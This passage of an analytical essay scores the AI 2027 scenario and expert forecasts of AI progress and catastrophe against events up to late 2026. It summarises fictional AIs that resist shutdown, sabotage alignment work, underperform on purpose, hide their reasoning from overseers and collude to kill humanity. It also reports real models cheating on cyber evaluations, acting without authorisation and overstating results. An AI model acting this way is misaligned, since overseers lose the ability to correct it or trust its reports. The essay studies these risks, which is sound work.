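The first three tasks were narrow enough that it was clear when they were finished. A laboratory either can or can't detect an unfamiliar coronavirus, and a bill is either drafted or not. Several of the Cygnus lessons use the phrase "further work is required", which doesn't specify when that work would be finished.

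They also had an owner who could do most of the work without waiting for others. Nearly every Cygnus lesson had a named owner, but that did not ensure it was finished. The lesson on managing excess deaths had seven owners, including the Home Office and the environment department, and was still unfinished in 2020. In South Korea, the task force that ran the exercise belonged to the agency whose laboratory would have to do the testing, so it did not have to persuade another department to act on the findings.

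The third condition was money or staff that the government could not easily divert to a more urgent problem. The research contracts survived Brexit because the government had already signed them. The social care work depended on officials whom the government reassigned.

Six actions are too few to prove a rule, and small tasks are easier to finish anyway. Small tasks also achieve less on their own. A pan-coronavirus test would have been of limited use to Britain in January 2020 without laboratories that could follow it with thousands of ordinary tests a day. South Korea paid for that larger capacity after a real outbreak frightened the country, as Taiwan did after SARS. Britain's 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild, and Hallett thinks it left the government with a false sense of security.

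Hallett has recommended that British governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and, within six months, a plan that names who will carry out each step. Under that rule, the public would have known by August 2016 that nobody was responsible for Alice's 12 actions. The rule does not require ministers to fund the steps, so it would not have kept the social care staff in their posts in 2019.

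## AI catastrophe scenarios and how they compare with events so far

Critics could compare the pandemic exercises with COVID-19. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so anyone testing an AI scenario can check only the steps before the disaster.

Researchers present these scenarios mainly as written stories or as exercises in which players act as governments and companies. The best-known story is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster, and three co-authors published in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Unlike the organisers of Event 201, who denied making a prediction, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to score their story against events.

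### From coding agents to loss of control

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In mid-2025, companies start selling AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents are unreliable, but they code well enough for OpenBrain to use them in its own research. Better AI then speeds up the development of the next AI, and most of the story's events result from this loop.

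AI 2027 measures the loop with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers better training methods but not extra computing power, which accounts for about half of normal progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
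|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Routine coding, under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Do most of OpenBrain's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperform every human AI researcher | 50 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Outperform the best humans at every mental task | Not given |

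OpenBrain loses control of its AIs because it can reward only what it can check. Its staff can catch a lie about a well-defined experiment, but on vaguer questions they reward answers that only look honest. Agent-3 learns to flatter its users and cover up failures, though it is not plotting anything. Agent-4, which OpenBrain trains mainly to succeed at hard tasks, develops its own goals, such as continuing its research and avoiding shutdown. It secretly sabotages alignment work, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

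It can do this partly because people can no longer read most of the systems' reasoning. Models of 2025 wrote out their reasoning in words. In the story, OpenBrain replaces most of this in March 2027 with long lists of numbers, which can carry over 1,000 times more information at each step but which people can't understand. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice bad intentions much more easily and the story should be more optimistic.

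OpenBrain's staff do find clues. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October 2027. By then DeepCent, which stole Agent-2 in February, is only two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

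The story splits here, and in one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust by giving excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs persuade their militaries to build robot armies, then agree on a peace treaty that is really a deal between the AIs. In mid-2030, their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

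In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down. It then builds less capable models that reason in English. The president uses the Defense Production Act, the law that confused the players in Crimson Contagion, to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the most powerful technology in the world. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

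### How the authors wrote the story

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, by asking what would follow from each. Whenever a draft reached an ending, the team discarded it and started again. They wrote the extinction ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point.

They also collected comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players took the parts of the leading company, the American and Chinese governments and the AIs. They reported that these games forced them to be more concrete than an ordinary discussion would. Their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. They considered everything after that much less certain, and thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five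 times slower or faster.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true, which also applies to pandemic scripts. But he said the detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

AI 2027 was misread as predicting that AI would probably match or exceed people at most mental work by 2027, which the authors later tried to correct. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for this but thought it more likely than not to happen later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that it is wrong. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then.

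Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a scenario he wrote in August 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the new scenario as its promised sequel. The 2021 scenario anticipated American chip export controls and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, though it got many other things wrong. That was a good result, but it reflects some hindsight selection too, since few people would have waited for a sequel if the first scenario had failed.

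### Exercises about advanced AI

The longest-running AI exercise with published results is Intelligence Rising. Teams play governments and leading AI companies, and decide over several rounds what to research, how much to spend on safety and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held over four years. It reports that races between teams were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that the theft of AI systems could change the course of a game. All three patterns also appear in the *AI 2027* scenario.

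This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The results are the facilitators' impressions rather than measurements. People who already worried about an AI race also wrote the rules, and players will race if the game rewards the team that finishes first. The exercises do show that intelligent people who understand the danger can still find it hard to stop, which is relevant to the committee vote in *AI 2027*.

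RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises resemble the pandemic exercises more closely. In "Robot Insurgency", players act as senior American officials during a wave of cyberattacks, at first without knowing whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own is responsible. The players' choices depended heavily on the answer, because threatening to retaliate might deter a government but not an AI acting on its own. RAND concluded that the United States needs better ways to quickly identify who or what is behind such an attack.

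The American government has also rehearsed a less dramatic problem, security incidents involving AI systems. In 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises on such incidents with officials and technology companies. In January 2025 it published a playbook that sets out what information companies should share after an incident and what the agency will do with it. Like the South Korean coronavirus test, the playbook was a small task with a clear owner. It was also voluntary and dealt with people attacking AI systems, not with AI systems escaping control.

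None of these exercises set dates, so there is nothing in them to score yet. *AI 2027* has dozens of dated claims.

### The authors' own marks

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their first set of AI 2027 predictions in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by AI Futures Project, the non-profit Kokotajlo founded, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

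Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because for the second the project dropped its claims about benchmark scores for mid-2025, where it had done badly, and some older claims about computing power, where it had mostly done well. It had reasons to drop outdated claims, but some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change of method.

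The combined figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measurable claims in the first grading concerned computing power. Counting each claim equally gave a mean of 75%, and averaging by category gave roughly 58–66%. To their credit, the authors chose the lower result.

This table sets the main claims for 2025 and 2026 beside what happened:

| Date in the story | Claim | What happened | Result |
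|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Personal-assistant agents go on sale, but few people use them | ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 and struggled to attract users | Right |
| Mid-2025 | The best model scores 85% on a standard coding test | The best score was 74.5% | Too fast |
| June 2025 | A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached that value by October | Too fast |
| Late 2025 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $20 billion | Slightly slow |
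| Late 2025 | The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 0–2 months | Wrong |
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up progress in training methods by 50% | Estimates disagree | Unclear |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI companies' research | No sign of it | Wrong |
| Mid-2026 | Chinese models are about six months behind | The gap was about seven months | Right |
| Mid-2026 | The leader can keep out top criminal hackers | OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not | Wrong |

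The miss on the coding test was larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the forecast was made. The forecast was for a gain of 13 points within months, and the actual gain was 2.5 points.

Some of the scenario's successful predictions were easy. Its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it was published, as its writers admit. Other predictions were too vague to be proven wrong. A reader who commented on the grading pointed out that the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" didn't specify how often.

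### Coding agents and automated research

The early 2026 chapter of *AI 2027* is called "Coding Automation", and its authors reasonably consider it one of their best. One reader on the forum LessWrong had objected that nobody was using Devin, an early coding agent, and that they had seen no agent that was genuinely useful. One of the authors replied that they might have set the starting level of coding ability too high. The reader had a point about the software of April 2025, but by that September Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

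It is harder to say how much these agents speed up programmers. In an experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI models, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early 2025 AI tools. A later METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times. They are well placed to judge, but they were rating their employer's product, and the programmers in METR's first experiment had also believed AI was making them faster.

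Even a true fourfold speed-up in coding would not speed up research fourfold. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the time a research project needs, and AI makes coding *u* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/u)

If coding is half the work of a research project and AI makes coding four times as fast, the project goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. In *AI 2027*, progress in training methods is 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 because of AI. The AI Futures Project thinks the real figure is behind schedule, mostly because it now believes AI helped less in early 2025 than it had assumed. It has acknowledged an argument that this judges the prediction too harshly, since the starting point was wrong as well as the speed.

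*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test from October 2026 of whether AI models can come up with good research ideas, the step before coding. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training technique and compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, while Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

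In the story, Agent-2 has the research judgement of a below-average OpenBrain scientist by January 2027. Models that reach 15% of one human result three months earlier don't seem close to that. But the test covered a single technique, and a fair test needs a model that has not read about the answer, which rules out some of the newest ones. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, at least on tasks where the right answer can be checked. Perhaps models can already pick a good idea from a list but still struggle to produce one and carry it through.

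Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. When one of its researchers tried this in February, the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks. That is fast progress, although work that scores 65% may still need a good deal of fixing by a colleague.

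The story's measure of coding ability can't settle whether AI progress is on the story's schedule. It uses an AI model's "time horizon", the length of the longest software tasks it can complete reliably, judged by how long they take a skilled person. When set to match the story, the AI Futures Project's original forecasting model gives a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while its newer one gives about a year. A real horizon of three months would therefore be well ahead of schedule under the original model but well behind under the newer one. Such long horizons are also becoming difficult to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

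### Hacking

Events have kept up with AI 2027 best in cyber capability. The scenario predicted that a model of late 2025 would be a good hacker, and that by February 2027 Agent-2 would be only a little worse than the best humans. When its authors assessed their predictions in February 2026, they found models very useful to human hackers but could not tell how well the models would hack alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that models try to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

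The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

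The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into. Even so, the change in eight months is large, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

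The institute had underestimated the speed. In November 2025 it thought the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Later models beat even the faster trend. *AI 2027* was closer to the truth about hacking than a reader who dismissed that part as science fiction would have been.

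### Governments and the public

AI 2027 did worse on politics. In its chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government takes control of AI research, starts merging the best teams and builds a giant computing centre beside a nuclear power station. The AI Futures Project accepts that this has not happened, since it would probably have heard by now. The scenario was right that Chinese models would trail by about half a year. The AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking, where the leading open models, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

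AI 2027 was too slow on the Pentagon's work with AI companies. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain's direct work for the Pentagon starts to grow in late 2026, but by July 2025 the Pentagon had already signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government's larger role in the scenario, including its seat on the committee that votes on Agent-4, does not begin until 2027.

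The forecasters say their biggest error was about public attention. They expected a growing share of people to name AI as an important problem, but the survey they had chosen shows no increase. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure when it contradicts their forecast. If the survey had shown a jump, they would probably have counted the prediction as a success.

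*AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario by the same authors, was published in July 2026 and aims to prevent the future described in *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants the final stages of development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). If governments followed this advice, *AI 2027* would turn out wrong, and its authors would welcome that.

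### The dispute over the timeline model

The sharpest criticism of *AI 2027* concerned the calculation behind its dates. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. *AI 2027* extended this trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. One version assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

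In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal showed what that assumption does. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the time needed for an endless series of doublings is:

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10d

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether today's models can handle tasks of one second or one hour. The forecast of a superhuman coder within a few years therefore came largely from the assumption about doubling times and only slightly from evidence about what models could do.

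There is a reasonable argument for a curve of this kind. An AI that can do any task a person can do has no limit on the length of task it can complete, so if such an AI is possible, its horizon must outgrow any steady trend at some point. But the argument gives no date for this and doesn't justify the figure of 10%.

titotal also noticed that a curve the authors had published did not come from their model. They later confirmed the mistake and corrected the graph. The correction changes the marks for coding. Measured against the original curve, time horizons had grown at 66% of the predicted pace by early 2026. Measured against the corrected one, they had grown at 104%.

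In July 2025, AI 2027 revised its model in response to much of the criticism, moving the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. At publication, its median was December 2028, but he had moved his own to 2030 to allow for errors he could not identify.

At the end of 2025 they replaced the model, and newspapers reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". That compares a median with a most likely year, so it exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo himself said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the story. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.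 A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code.

The project's latest method partly avoids titotal's objection. It starts with the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, and assumes that the amount by which this factor exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are a factor of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

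| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Time until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff's estimate) | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's guess) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04 (METR's lowest figure) | 5 months | 44 months |

The disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today therefore shifts the forecast by about three years. Kokotajlo is reassured that two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, give nearly the same date. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, and that Lifland had looked at some results before choosing his inputs. Three methods from the same authors are also less independent than methods from three separate teams would be.

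### The steps that nobody has tested

The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to October 2027, so nothing that happened by December 2026 can favour one over the other, however accurate the scenario's predictions about revenue or hacking were. The authors' method of grading the scenario doesn't test the later events either. It measures how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path and shifts the later dates to match, which assumes that the later steps will happen at all. At 65% of the original pace, for example, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029 instead of December 2027.

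The catastrophe requires AI to outperform human researchers, acquire goals that its developers did not intend, hide those goals during testing, and gain enough control over weapons and factories to do without people. If AI had improved just as quickly but done what its developers wanted, the results on most of the graded measures would have been much the same.

Evidence about misbehaviour is more relevant, and some of it is worrying. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents at the AI Security Institute took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means breaking into a target through software from an outside supplier. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra took this kind of unauthorised action more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also found models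 cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

These models resemble Agent-3 more than Agent-4. Agent-3 cuts corners and makes poor results look good, as the models in Epoch AI's test did, but it has no long-term plan. An agent that breaks rules to finish its current task may never develop such a plan, though it could still do serious damage. Agent-3 does not appear in the story until March 2027, so real models have shown this kind of misbehaviour sooner.

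## Numerical forecasts of AI progress and AI catastrophe, and their record

*AI 2027* describes how AI could kill nearly everyone, but the story itself includes no estimate of how likely that is. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group that works with Philip Tetlock, has been collecting probabilities for such events since 2022. It also asks shorter-term questions, and enough of these now have answers to show how well its forecasters anticipated AI progress.

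### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to the institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The experts worked on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or threats to humanity in general. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics.

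Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of experts or teams of superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist |
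|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI rows, where the specialists are AI experts, come from an article in The Economist quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

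Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument "neither side materially moved the other's views". The format may partly explain this. One participant recalled mostly anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details.

The 3% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022, because the experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Roughly half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

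People's estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds such as "1 in 1,000". The second group's estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought that the wording would affect the tournament's participants less. This is plausible, since many already had firm views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

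### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU), comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

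| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For each result, dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly it favours the specialists. The ratio is about 2 for QuALITY and nearly 4 for the olympiad. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results were independent. All four depended on large language models improving faster than expected, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

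The specialists' advantage disappeared on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate.

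Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions favored these methods because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

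### Panels since 2025

The institute's larger project is a standing panel that answers a new survey about once a month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

One of the first questions concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI had scored 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, an AI writer and member of the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

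The panel's question covered the first three tiers of the benchmark. Tier 4 contains research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Part of that rise could be an artefact of faulty problems, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a June update that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Errors on that scale could have capped the best score at around 60%, but they can't explain a score of 5%.

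Other forecasts did better, especially those that looked only a year ahead:

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (public survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Basic computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 (public survey) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 (public survey) | 62% | 82% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (panel) | About 4% | 5.7% |
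| Longest software task done with 80% reliability, end of 2026 (panel experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first three rows are medians from a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Respondents also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is fair for forecasts of AI's abilities made several years ahead, but too sweeping for one-year forecasts or forecasts of AI's wider effects. Todd himself notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large change in employment or economic output by now.

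The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve such a problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow.

The panel's forecasts on this question are hard to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027 and 40% for 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about 20% for 2030. His 2% will probably earn a nearly perfect score,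 although AI solved the problem more than a year before the 2027 deadline. The 2% reflects the wait for acceptance, so it would be wrong to read it as a judgement about AI's mathematical ability.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. Their average forecast of AI's effect on society rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while the experts' rose by 0.20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

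### The latest odds of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe as deadly as the one in the tournament's questions. The experts gave one estimate for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and another for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then. Both estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The other two columns come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), for which four leading AI models answered a similar question in September.

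| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, overall | Experts, rapid progress | AI models, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The experts' overall figure for 2100 is 5%, compared with the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022, although AI has improved much faster than either group expected. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people. A government can't use an estimate that changes this much with the choice of panel to judge whether the danger has grown.

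The AI models' figures are harder to interpret. In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions, such as those about elections and prices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual questions. The four models' estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

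The panel considers a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. This implies a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031, so the forecast may be tested within the forecasters' lifetimes.

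### Forecasts about AI and epidemics

The 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how a forecast can be wrong about when a danger will arrive while its estimate of the danger's size remains untested. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The superforecasters expected a smaller increase, to about double their starting estimate.

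Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level before 2030, but a test found that it already had in early 2025, before the institute published the study. The experts also estimated that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%.

The experts were therefore off by about five years on capability. Their estimate of the harm could still be right, far too high or far too low. Two years without such an epidemic are almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is 1.5% (a 97% chance) or 0.3% (a 99.4% chance).

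### What a quiet year can show

The same problem affects every forecast of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and at first both seem equally believable. After a year without a catastrophe, the odds in favour of the first forecaster are:

(1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.001) = 0.99 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.991

The odds have moved from 1:1 to 0.991:1, so someone who gave each forecaster a 50% chance of being right should now give the first one a 49.8% chance.

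| Years without a catastrophe | Chance that the 1% forecaster is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.8% |
| 10 | 47.7% |
| 77 | 33% |
| 254 | 9% |

The lower estimate becomes twice as believable as the higher one only after 77 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but too late for the forecast to be of much use, and an extinction would leave nobody to score it. The calculation also assumes a constant risk. If the danger comes only from AI more capable than today's, quiet years before such AI exists are even weaker evidence for the lower estimate.

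Forecasters of ordinary events can be checked by their answers to many questions, but checking odds as small as 0.1% takes thousands of cases, and there have been no AI catastrophes so far. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasting tournaments fit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are "elusive". For instance, a $100 billion power failure caused by faulty AI software would settle the panel's question about a smaller disaster but would be little evidence about whether AI might deliberately kill people.

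### Being right about speed and wrong about harm

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored every few months, and there is some reason to trust the people whose forecasts score best. Someone who understood in 2022 how quickly language models would improve may also understand other things about them, including how they might go wrong. And anyone who once thought dangerous AI was 50 years away, and now thinks it is five, has good reason to raise their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

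How far to raise it depends on a second judgement. Roughly, the chance of a catastrophe by some date is:

P(catastrophe) = P(highly capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given highly capable AI)

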